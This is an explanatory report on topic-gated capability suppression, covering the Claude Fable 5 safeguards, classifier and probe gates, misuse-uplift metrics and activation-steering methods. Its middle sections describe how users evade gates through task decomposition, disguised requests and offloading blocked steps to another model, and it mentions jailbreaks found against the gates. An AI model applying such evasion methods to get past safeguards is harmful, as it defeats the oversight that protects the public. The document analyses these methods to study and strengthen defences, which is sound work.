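# Can topic-gated capability suppression survive task decomposition and disguised requests?

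## What topic-gated suppression is and where it has been used

Topic-gated capability suppression runs a general-purpose AI model at full strength on most requests and at reduced strength on requests about a restricted subject, such as offensive hacking or the more dangerous parts of biology. The developer adds a detector, called the topic gate, which decides whether a request belongs to the restricted subject, and an intervention, which lowers the model's capability when the gate fires. The method is attractive because the knowledge stays in the model, so the developer can lift the gate for people it trusts. However, this also means that other users might find ways to get at that knowledge.

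A language model cuts text into short pieces called tokens, turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic before it predicts the next token. The arithmetic uses weights, which are numbers set during training that stay the same from one request to the next. The intermediate lists, called activations, change with every request and carry a good deal of information about the text's topic.

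A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. It learns from labeled examples, gives each new input a score, and flags the input if the score passes a threshold the developer chose. A topic gate is one classifier, or several run in sequence, applied to the user's text, the model's reply, the model's activations, or some mix of these. A probe is a small classifier that reads activations directly.

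Suppression in the strict sense means that the same model answers, but less capably. The developer might add a steering vector, a direction in activation space that shifts the model's behavior, or rewrite the prompt before the model reads it. In a refusal, the model declines because it was trained to decline such requests, and its abilities are unchanged. With fallback, a less capable model handles the flagged request. Removal happens before anyone sends a request. The developer leaves the dangerous material out of training, or tries to delete the capability from the weights afterwards, and so doesn't need a gate.

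A refusal or an announced fallback shows the user which request triggered the gate, but with silent suppression the user may unknowingly carry a bad answer into the next step. Under every gated method, a request that the gate misses gets the full model. Most published evidence on evasion concerns refusals and blocking classifiers, and it applies to steering-based suppression only where it concerns getting past the gate.

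### Claude Fable 5

Only one deployment of topic-gated suppression has much documentation. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety document released with them, the two models have the same weights, but Fable 5 has additional safeguards. Comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5 is therefore a very clean way to measure how much of the model's capability remains when those safeguards are triggered.

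The gates cover four domains. In cybersecurity, they apply to exploiting software flaws and other offensive work, including dual-use work that defenders might also need. A probe screens all traffic and sends whatever it flags to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The system combines the outputs of the probe and the classifier to decide whether to block the flagged traffic.

Anthropic wrote in its launch post that most biology and chemistry requests would trigger the gate at first, because the company wanted a safe release quickly and accepted overly broad safeguards to achieve it. Its example of the danger was the design of viral shells, a step in gene therapy that could also help somebody design a harmful virus.

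Distillation, or training a rival model on a stronger model's outputs, is an odd fit for a list of topics because a person can distill a model by asking it about anything. The remaining domain is frontier AI development, which covers pretraining pipelines, infrastructure for training across many machines, and accelerator chip design. Anthropic said it worried that Fable would speed up other developers in this domain whose systems pose similar risks but have weaker safeguards.

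The gates are separate, so the company can lift one and keep another. It planned to give selected biologists the model with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber safeguards on. This would be much harder to arrange if the company had removed the knowledge from the weights.

When Fable 5's safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation were triggered at launch, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, answered instead, and users could see the switch. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the card's original passage on frontier AI development, which Anthropic has since replaced. According to that passage, Fable 5 would not fall back to another model on such requests, and the safeguards would "not be visible to the user." Anthropic would instead limit the model's effectiveness through methods such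 as prompt modification, steering vectors or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which retrains a model by adjusting or adding a small set of weights. The passage does not specify which of these methods Anthropic actually used. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

The plan lasted about two days. Researchers and developers objected to answers being weakened without notice, and on 10 June *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported the company's apology and its decision to make the safeguard visible. Under the revised card of 11 June, requests on frontier AI development fall back to Opus 4.8, as requests on the other gated topics do.

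Anthropic explained why it had chosen an invisible safeguard in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. The company argued that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and robustness takes time, while an invisible one can stay narrow and make few mistakes. The blogger thezvi made the same point in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, writing that a visible downgrade lets anyone learn, request by request, what triggers the classifier. The developer then has to widen the gate to compensate, and Anthropic warned that the visible version would flag more harmless requests for a while.

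Little else about the silent version is on record. In the model welfare passage of the revised card, Anthropic described it as a runtime modification of Claude's capabilities and said early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model. The version that launched did not increase apparent distress. Neither observation shows how much worse the model became at tasks such as building a pretraining pipeline, which would be more useful to know.

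Anthropic has since changed the gates. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned from a suspension in June with a new classifier. In August, Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% but still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). With Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept the cyber gate on the same dual-use exchanges but began to allow some vulnerability discovery. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the same basic design for the current version, with one underlying model and strong cyber and biology safeguards on the public release.

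### What happens when the gate fires

At launch, flagged requests in the web, desktop and mobile apps went straight to the latest Opus model, and the user saw a notice naming that model. The Messages API, which developers use to call the model from their own programs, blocked flagged requests by default and returned a reason with a category. Developers could retry blocked requests in their own code, or opt in to having Anthropic's servers pass them to a fallback model.

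The API still works this way, with more detail. Anthropic's current developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, lists five categories: cyber, biology, frontier model development, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning (the closest match to the old distillation gate), and other harms. A classifier can block a request before the model produces any output or partway through an answer. When another model takes over, the response names it. The permitted substitutes for Fable 5 are fairly capable; Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists them as Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Anthropic also distinguishes classifier blocks from the model's own refusals. Both return the same "refusal" label, and the category shows developers which classifier blocked the request.

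Two details of the API make the gate harder and more expensive to test. If the developer has switched on fallback, a flagged request normally sends later requests in the same conversation directly to the weaker model for about an hour. Anthropic also charges for requests that it blocks before any output in biology, frontier development and reasoning extraction, where it measures few false positives. It says this is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards. Blocked cyber requests are free unless the model had already started to answer.

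The gates usually don't fire on ordinary work. Anthropic reported at launch that they fired in fewer than 5% of sessions, even though it had deliberately set them to catch some harmless requests. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems from real software projects, Fable 5 scored 80% and Mythos 5 scored 80.3%.

Results differed on Terminal-Bench 2.1, whose tasks take place in a command line. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, the model triggered a safeguard and Opus 4.8 finished the task. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8 alone. An average of the Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 scores, weighted by the share of trials each would handle, is about 87%. Fable 5 may have scored lower than this because the flagged tasks were harder than average for Opus, because switching models mid-task hurt performance, or because of chance, given that there were a few hundred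 trials.

### Three ways around the gate

The user considered here has ordinary access through an account on the app or the API. They can send requests, read the answers, reword and try again, but they cannot see the weights or activations or switch off the classifiers. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) also gives the attacker a weaker model that runs locally and complies with harmful requests.

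A topic gate doesn't protect against theft of the weights, because a thief can run the model without the gate. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unguarded biological capabilities, for instance by stealing the weights.

Without stealing the model, a user can try to get around the gate in three ways. The first is decomposition, in which the user splits the task into parts that each look acceptable and then combines the answers. Brown and colleagues cite a threat report on people who sought remote jobs under false identities and asked a model for cover letters and interview answers, each request harmless by itself. The second is to disguise the request by renaming its concepts or hiding its purpose, so that it no longer resembles what the gate was trained to flag. The third is to take the blocked part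 of the work to a different model and use the strong one for everything else. In practice these methods overlap, and the decomposition attack that Brown and colleagues test already relies on a weak local model to assemble the final answer.

Splitting a task gets around the gate when the gate evaluates each request separately. Disguising a request works when the gate's training examples don't cover that way of phrasing it. Taking the blocked part to another model works however good the gate is, as long as that part doesn't need a strong model.

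### What it means for suppression to survive

Some requests will always slip through, and counting them is a poor test. The better question is whether a user completes more restricted tasks with the safeguarded model than they could have managed without it. Brown and colleagues call the difference misuse uplift:

$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T)$$

T is a set of restricted tasks. The first rate is the share of tasks in T that a user completes with the safeguarded model's help, by any route. The second is the share that the weak unrestricted model completes when asked directly. Suppression survives an evasion method if the difference between the two rates stays near zero when users apply that method.

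A hypothetical comparison of two gates shows how far uplift can differ from the leak rate. Suppose that every task has ten steps and the weak model can do nine of them reliably. It gets the tenth right in 20% of tasks, while the strong model does so in 80%. Users turn to the weak model whenever the gate blocks them. With no gate, uplift would be 60 percentage points.

| | Gate A | Gate B |
|---|---|---|
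| Requests about easy steps that it misses | 40% | 1% |
| Requests about the hard step that it misses | 2% | 50% |
| All requests that it misses | 36% | 6% |
| Tasks that users complete | 21.2% | 50% |
| Misuse uplift | 1.2 points | 30 points |

Gate A leaks six times as often as gate B but still keeps uplift close to zero, because the weak model would have given nearly all of the leaked help anyway. Gate B leaks less often but fails to prevent uplift, because it lets through help that the weak model would not have given.

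Longer tasks can also help the defender. Suppose a task has ten hard steps, the gate independently misses each request with 70% probability, and a single block returns the user to the weak model for the whole task. Only about 3% of tasks (0.7^10) then avoid a block and stay on the strong model, and uplift is under 2 points.

ExploitBench has a model build exploits for known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine over as many as 300 turns. In Fable 5's test, the cyber gate let many single turns pass but flagged 407 of 410 episodes, after 27 turns on average. The early passes may not all be misses, since those turns may hold nothing worth flagging. Checking many turns also doesn't help if one trick fools the gate every time, because the misses are then no longer independent. Anthropic had people look for such a trick, known as a universal jailbreak, before the launch. An external bug bounty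 found none in over 1,000 hours of testing, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first round.

Measured uplift also depends heavily on the choice of weak model. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives no uplift on cyber tasks relative to Opus 4.8, because in its tests the classifiers fired consistently and the system fell back to Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 is far better than the models Brown and colleagues use as their baseline, such as Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with freely available weights. Someone whose real alternative is a model like Qwen2.5-7B could gain from Opus 4.8 itself, within the limits of its safeguards, and comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 would not measure that gain. The baseline also rises whenever a better unrestricted model comes out, which reduces uplift even if the gate has not improved.

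The tasks also have to be hard enough to measure uplift. Brown and colleagues found that web searches and unaligned open models could solve most existing safety tests, so such tests would show almost no uplift even if the gate blocked nothing. They therefore keep only questions that weak models get wrong, well-guarded strong models refuse, and a strong model that doesn't refuse can answer.

Silent suppression, unlike fallback, can push uplift below zero. A user who sees a block can switch to the weak model and lose only time, but one who trusts a silently weakened answer may finish fewer tasks than the weak model would have alone. In that respect, the safeguard Anthropic withdrew could in principle have held up better than the one that replaced it.

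## How a gate decides that a request belongs to the topic

A request that the gate misses gets the full model, so the gate's accuracy limits how well suppression can work. Most of the published detail on how gates work comes from blocking classifiers. Anthropic built these to keep its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and later modeled Fable 5's cyber gate on them. Findings about detection should also apply to steering-based suppression, because a developer can connect the same detector to a refusal, a fallback model or a steering vector. Conditional activation steering both detects the topic and weakens the capability within the model's activations.

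### What the gate reads

The simplest gate classifies the user's prompt before the model answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) paired a prompt classifier with a second one that scores the answer after each token the model writes. The system cuts the answer off as soon as a score passes the threshold. Users see the text as it is written, so they keep whatever appeared before the cutoff.

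A gate that scores the answer separately from the prompt can miss harmful answers, because a line such as "use the second one, for twice as long" means nothing without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem with an exchange classifier, which scores the prompt first and then keeps scoring the answer as it grows, together with the conversation before it. It used about 50% more compute than the earlier pair of separate prompt and answer classifiers, because a larger model had to read every answer, but human testers found serious ways past it less often.

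Fable 5's gates also check earlier messages in the conversation. Anthropic warns on its help pages that the safeguards may trigger again if a user switches back to Fable 5 after a fallback, because the original request is still in the conversation. Someone who spreads a task over one long conversation therefore gives the gate more evidence than someone who starts a new conversation for each part.

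A probe adds almost no computation, because it reads activations that the protected model computes anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. In tests on recorded jailbreak attempts, their probe on Claude Sonnet 4 caught almost as many as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless science questions.

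### Training on written rules

Sharma and colleagues start with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that describes permitted and restricted content. In their chemical weapons example, the restricted list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes high-school chemistry and the properties of household products. A model without safety training then writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers multiply these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in known jailbreak styles. They also add ordinary harmless conversations so that the classifier is trained on plenty of text it should allow.

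The permitted list matters as much as the restricted one, because a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry might treat all chemistry as forbidden. Sharma and colleagues found they needed explicit permitted categories to limit needless refusals. Since the rules are text, a developer can move the boundary by editing them, generating new examples and retraining.

Anthropic started the data for Fable 5's cyber gate with exchanges that broke its rules, then added imitations of the jailbreaks that worried it most and attacks generated by automated testers. It weighted the data toward long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because it thinks these tasks make widespread abuse possible.

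The training labels describe whole exchanges, while the gate has to decide partway through one. This is awkward, because a harmful conversation and a harmless one can open with the same paragraphs. Cunningham and colleagues dealt with it in two steps. Their probe computes a score for each token from the activations $a_t$, using learned weights $\theta$ and a constant $b$, and during training it averages the scores over the last 16 tokens:

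$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15}\left(\theta^\top a_{t-k} + b\right)$$

Averaging keeps one odd token from triggering the gate. The training procedure then gives the error at each token a weight that grows with the score there:

$$\omega_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}}$$

If every token counted equally, training would push the probe toward a score of 50% throughout the opening that harmful and harmless conversations share. With these weights, low-scoring tokens hardly count, so the probe can score the opening as harmless and raise its score when the conversation turns harmful. But a high score at any point in a harmless conversation gets a large weight and a heavy penalty, which suits a system in which one flag ends the answer.

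### Turning a score into a decision

A developer chooses the threshold by deciding how many false positives to accept. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits. On WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the system could raise the false positive rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations and flag at most 5% of single questions. The limit was also 5 percentage points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful.

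These limits affect how often users are refused. An early prototype tuned for robustness refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. With better training and new thresholds, classifiers for the same set of weapons topics had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%. A version that covered only chemical weapons added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate.

Running a good classifier on all traffic is expensive, so developers often put a cheap check in front of it. Cunningham and colleagues' final system has the same two stages as Fable 5's cyber gate, and its probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. For those exchanges, the system computes

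$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

and compares the result with the threshold. In a month-long trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, it flagged 0.05% of queries, or fewer than one in a hundred of those the probe had escalated. The computing overhead was 3.5% of that of the older pair of classifiers.

Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable, because each one only adds some computation. Misses are more serious, since a request that the probe lets through never reaches the better classifier. Using both scores in the final decision helps because the two detectors tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found less agreement between the probe's scores and a text classifier's than between the scores of two text classifiers.

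Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of a different arrangement, in which a fast first classifier determines whether content is related to biology. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, describes a similar system for GPT-5.6, a model family that OpenAI rates as highly capable in both biology and cybersecurity. A topical classifier flags content in either field, and a model trained to reason about safety then examines it. In such a system, a request's topic determines only whether it gets a closer look.

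### Subject and intent

A harm gate checks a request for signs of harmful intent, while a topic gate checks its subject. Both may use the same classifier, with different rules and labels. Developers train a harm gate on examples of dangerous and innocent requests, and a topic gate on examples inside and outside a field. The table shows how an ideal gate of each kind would treat four hypothetical requests if virology were the restricted subject.

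| Request | Harm gate | Topic gate |
|---|---|---|
| Open request for help making a virus more dangerous | Flags | Flags |
| Question about how viral shells assemble, from someone with a hidden weapons project | Passes | Flags |
| The same question, from a gene therapy researcher | Passes | Flags |
| Question about freezer maintenance, from the person with the weapons project | Passes | Passes |

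When a researcher and an attacker ask about viral shells in the same words, a classifier that sees only the text can't tell them apart. A topic gate blocks both. This makes it better than a harm gate at stopping someone who splits a task into harmless-looking questions, but it also keeps the researcher from getting an answer. It still lets through any part of the task that falls outside the topic, and a weapons project includes plenty of such work, like maintaining freezers.

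In biology, Anthropic moved from something close to a harm gate to something close to a topic gate. It had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. In the launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that it was no longer certain this was enough, because well-resourced groups might seek help with risky research and models had become better at real scientific work. Both reasons concern people who can make a dangerous project look like ordinary science.

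In its GPT-5 documentation, OpenAI also criticized judging requests by intent. It argued that yes-or-no refusals work badly for biology and cybersecurity, since a general answer may be safe while a detailed one gives an attacker real help. It therefore trained the model to limit what its answers contain, rather than guess the user's purpose. But several answers that are each safe could still add up to something dangerous.

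If a topic classifier sends the requests it flags to a second model that checks for harm, the system as a whole behaves like a harm gate, because it blocks only requests that fail both checks. The question about viral shells will fail the first check but may pass the second.

Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, tested whether developers can restrict a model by subject. They wanted to keep business chatbots to their assigned work, so they had the model accept a few kinds of task and reject everything else, the reverse of Fable 5's arrangement. In one experiment with Mistral 7B, a small open model, they allowed several classification and writing tasks. They then measured how often the model rejected forbidden tasks, including both kinds used as training examples and kinds that no method had trained on.

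| Method | Rejected: forbidden, in training examples | Rejected: forbidden, unfamiliar | Rejected: allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction to the model | 70% | 42% | 10% |
| Training the model to refuse | 95% | 28% | 1% |
| Probe on activations | 100% | 91% | 19% |

The probe recognized unfamiliar forbidden tasks far better than the other two methods, but it rejected nearly a fifth of the allowed requests. When the researchers allowed mathematics and programming instead, it wrongly rejected only 4%. Training the model to refuse worked much better with more varied examples. The researchers could also draw quite fine boundaries, such as allowing summaries of news but not of other texts. Still, telling a summary from a movie review is probably easier than telling a vaccine project from a weapons project, so these results are encouraging mainly for gates that sort requests by subject.

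### How wide Anthropic made the gates

After Fable 5's suspension in June, Anthropic published the categories that its cyber classifiers are meant to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until there are better ways to limit access to trusted users |
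| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, patching, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, with some blocks by mistake |

Anthropic wrote that legitimate and harmful cases of high-risk dual use differ in who is doing the work and under what authorization. A classifier can't check either from the text, so the company blocks the whole category, as a topic gate would. Elsewhere, it separates requests about the same subject. It classes reverse engineering malware as benign and debugging malware as prohibited, though both involve close study of the same code.

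The rule on finding software flaws depends on what other models can do. A flaw that only Fable 5 can find today may move to the low-risk category once a competitor's model can find it too. Identical requests to check a file for bugs may also lead to an obvious flaw in one case and an obscure one in another. A gate that reads only the prompt cannot distinguish these cases, so the system has to monitor what the model finds.

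Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) defines the safety margin as the probably harmless requests that the gates block on purpose, so a request must look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In cybersecurity, it covers a good deal of low-risk dual-use work and some benign work.

Because of the margin, a trick that moves the gate's effective boundary a little mostly exposes requests that were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic put the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June in this group, including the one by Amazon researchers that led to the suspension. The researchers had prompted the model to identify software flaws that weaker models could also find. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but this increased false positives in routine coding and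 debugging.

The launch figure of fewer than 5% of sessions with a fallback is a poor measure of the gate's accuracy, because it combines correct flags, deliberate blocks inside the margin and mistakes. It also averages over all users. The launch gate blocked almost all biology queries, so a biologist would have seen fallbacks constantly, while a web developer might never have seen one.

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in August. Anthropic rewrote the rules over several weeks, described the permitted uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could then explain lab results and symptoms, teach biology and give health workers more help. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model,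 by then Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

The 85% also gives a rough idea of how broad the launch gate was. If the new classifier still catches every request the old one caught that Anthropic wants to restrict, then at most 15% of the old fallbacks involved restricted content, and the rest were questions the company was willing to answer two months later. If the new classifier misses some of those restricted requests, the launch gate was somewhat more precise than that. Anthropic reported only that the new version still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research, and gave no figure for misses.

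A narrower gate also lets more pieces of a split task through. Before August, a textbook question that formed part of a dangerous project would probably have gone to Opus. Now Fable 5 is likely to answer it, and the gate has to catch the project at one of its more specialized steps. This may be a reasonable trade, since many weaker models can also answer textbook questions.

### Why most flags can be wrong

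Restricted requests are rare, and this makes even an accurate gate wrong most of the time. Take a million requests, of which 300 really belong to the restricted topic. Suppose the gate has 99% recall, meaning that it flags 99% of the requests it should, and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, meaning that it also flags 0.5% of all the others. It catches 297 of the 300. It also flags about 5,000 of the remaining 999,700, so fewer than 6% of its flags are right:

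$$\frac{0.99 \times 300}{0.99 \times 300 + 0.005 \times 999{,}700} \approx 5.6\%$$

Perfect recall would barely change this, because it would add only three correct flags. Almost everything depends on the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 297 | about 5,000 | 5.6% |
| 0.05% | 297 | about 500 | 37% |
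| 0.03% | 297 | about 300 | 50% |
| 0.005% | 297 | about 50 | 86% |

The example is hypothetical, but its scale is realistic. In the passage Willison quoted, Anthropic expected its silent safeguard to affect 0.03% of traffic, or 300 requests in a million. That figure includes requests flagged by mistake and excludes any the gate misses, so the number truly in scope could be lower or higher. But a gate that flags 0.03% of traffic can't have a false-positive rate much above 0.03%, which is far below the 0.5% in the example. By the same reasoning, Cunningham and colleagues' weapons classifier, which flagged 0.05% of traffic, can't have had a false-positive rate much above 0.05%.

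A second check can raise the share of flags that are correct. Suppose a better classifier reviews the roughly 5,300 flags in the example, keeps 99% of the correct ones and clears 90% of the wrong ones. About 294 correct flags and 500 wrong ones remain, so the correct share rises from under 6% to 37%. The gain is smaller if both classifiers wrongly flag the same harmless requests.

False positives also fall mostly on people who work close to the restricted topic. If 10,000 of the million requests come from legitimate work in a neighboring field, and nearly all of the 5,000 wrong flags are on those requests, the gate blocks about half of them, even though the average false positive rate is only 0.5%. Sharma and colleagues saw a milder version of this, with false positives increasing more on chemistry questions than on general traffic.

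The harm from a wrong flag depends on the intervention behind the gate. Constantin reported that some Fable 5 sessions stopped mid-task before the August change, which is disruptive but at least obvious. Under silent suppression, the people behind those 5,000 requests would see no block to complain about, so the developer would lose one of its main ways of finding mistakes.

### Where the boundary is hardest to draw

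Frontier model development probably overlaps with ordinary engineering more than pathogen work overlaps with ordinary biology. Dangerous pathogens have names, and most people rarely need to ask how to grow them. A company training a large model, by contrast, spends much of its time moving data, scheduling jobs and repairing crashed programs, as many other software companies do. Anthropic's new cyber classifier had trouble with coding and debugging, which lends some support to this, since that gate has to separate restricted work from everyday programming.

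Anthropic's description of biology is a problem for the other half of the claim, because good and bad projects can share many steps. Scientists make a live vaccine by growing the pathogen it is meant to protect against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. After weeks of rewriting its rules, Anthropic still blocked virology and toxicology as a whole.

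The best evidence on error rates doesn't fit the claim neatly either. Anthropic's billing rules for blocked requests, described earlier, are based on measured false positives being rare in both frontier model development and biology. The rules make an exception for cybersecurity, which is the messy domain by that measure. However, a gate can also have few false positives because it is narrow and misses many requests that belong to the topic. Anthropic's system card describes the frontier development classifiers as narrowly targeted and gives no error rates for them.

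The claim holds up better if it is only about subject. Within about two months of launch, Anthropic managed to separate coursework and lab results from virology, but it couldn't separate helpful virology from harmful virology, a distinction that depends on purpose. Purpose matters less in frontier model development, because Anthropic is concerned about the faster pace of AI development, which well-meaning developers can also cause. But in that field the subject itself is unclear. Code that feeds data to a training run may look much the same at a leading AI company and in a university course, and a request for one function may not reveal the size of the run.

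A whole pretraining pipeline is easy to recognize, but many of its parts look like ordinary software. The central laboratory steps of a pathogen project probably still look like virology even when a user asks about them one at a time. A topic gate should therefore hold up better against task splitting in virology than in frontier model development. Cybersecurity probably falls in between, because an exploit is fairly distinctive but the search for a flaw can look like debugging.

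## How the capability is lowered once the gate fires

What the user loses when a gate fires depends on the intervention it triggers. Anthropic named steering vectors, prompt modification and light fine-tuning as possible methods for its silent safeguard. Much has been published on steering, but most of it is about changing a model's behavior, such as making it refuse or stopping it from being rude. Few researchers have tried to make a model worse at a subject. Nearly all the published tests use small open models, so they are only a rough guide to how steering would work on a model like Fable 5.

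### How a steering vector works

The activations for one token at one layer are a list of numbers, often a few thousand, that can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Activations for texts that share a property, such as politeness, tend to differ in a similar direction from activations for texts that lack it. Steering relies on this pattern, which researchers call the linear representation hypothesis.

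To find the direction for refusal, a developer collects pairs of texts that differ in little else. One text might be a question followed by the opening of a refusal, and the other the same question followed by the opening of a helpful answer. The developer runs both sets through the model, records the activations at a chosen layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v = \mu_{\text{refuse}} - \mu_{\text{comply}}$$

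The subject of the questions largely cancels out, because it is the same in both sets. When a user later sends a request, the system adds the vector to the activations $h$ at that layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how much of the vector the system adds. Later layers compute from $h'$ instead of $h$, which makes the model more likely to refuse when $\alpha$ is positive and less likely when it is negative. The weights stay the same, and the system can start or stop adding the vector at any token.

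If the system adds a refusal vector to every request, the model also starts refusing harmless questions. A topic-gated safeguard that uses steering therefore needs a way to turn the steering on selectively.

### Conditional activation steering

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called CAST that uses two vectors. The condition vector $c$ acts as the gate by recognizing a kind of request, and the behavior vector $v$ changes the response.

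The behavior vector came from 10,000 contrasting pairs, which combined 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings of refusals or compliant answers. Activations were recorded over the openings only. The vector was computed with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the examples vary most, rather than by subtracting averages. The condition vector came from 4,050 generated harmful prompts in 45 categories, each matched with a harmless one, with activations averaged over the whole prompt.

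When a new request arrives, the system projects its activations onto the condition vector and measures the cosine similarity between the activations and the projection:

$$s = \cos\left(h,\ \frac{c \cdot h}{c \cdot c}\,c\right)$$

The result is close to 1 if the activations line up with the condition vector and close to 0 if they have almost nothing to do with it. In practice, Lee and colleagues also apply a smoothing function to the projection. The system then steers only if $s$ is on the chosen side of a threshold $\theta$:

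$$h' = h + f(s)\,\alpha v, \qquad f(s) = 1 \text{ if the condition is met, and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

An automated search chooses the layer, the threshold, and whether the condition is met above or below that threshold, picking the combination that best separates the training prompts. In Hermes 2 Pro, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the system checked the condition at layer 7 and steered when $s$ was below 0.048. Once the condition is met, the system keeps adding the behavior vector for the rest of the answer.

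Lee and colleagues tested the method on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that they had not used to build the vectors. The table gives the share that three of the models refused.

| Model | Harmful, before | Harmful, with CAST | Harmless, before | Harmless, with CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat (1.8B) | 45.8% | 90.7% | 0% | 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT (7B) | 53.1% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro (8B) | 19.3% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

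They also built condition vectors for individual topics, including legal opinions, health advice and hate speech. A developer can join these with "or" to restrict several topics at once, or reverse the comparison so that the model answers on one topic and refuses everything else. The reversed version worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, because hate speech is less like the other topics. Steering gates, like other gates, are therefore less reliable for subjects that overlap with ordinary work.

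The low refusal rates on harmless prompts probably understate how often CAST refuses harmless requests. Lee and colleagues drew their harmless training and test prompts from the same collection of general instructions, so the test could not reveal mistakes on very different material. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng and colleagues (2025) ran CAST on two sets of mathematics problems, and every model they tested scored 0%. With Llama 3.1 8B, most of the problems fell on the harmful side of the threshold, and the model refused to solve them.

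CAST can also miss a restricted topic that first comes up in the model's answer. According to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which compares several ways to make models refuse selectively, the published CAST code checks the condition only while the model reads the prompt. If a vague request leads to a restricted topic halfway through the answer, the model keeps its full capability for the rest.

### Finer control of the dose

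CAST applies either the full dose or nothing. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, or DSAS, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) let the dose vary from token to token. They train a small classifier at each layer on 32 examples of unwanted text and 32 neutral ones. Its output $g(h)$, a number between 0 and 1, scales the intervention. For a simple steering vector, the formula becomes

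$$h' = h + \alpha\, g(h)\, v$$

The system can therefore start steering in the middle of an answer and ease off when the subject changes.

The researchers tested DSAS on reducing toxic language. For each method, they chose the strength that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering MMLU scores by more than 3%. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

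| Share of toxic answers | Gemma 2 (2B) | Qwen 2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| CAST | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| Steering vector on every request | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| The same vector with DSAS | 3.5% | 9.8% |

On Gemma, CAST did much worse than steering every request, probably because its trigger often failed to fire. An all-or-nothing gate protects ordinary requests well, but when it misses a request it should catch, the user gets the full capability. DSAS might still apply weaker steering when its classifier gives an intermediate score.

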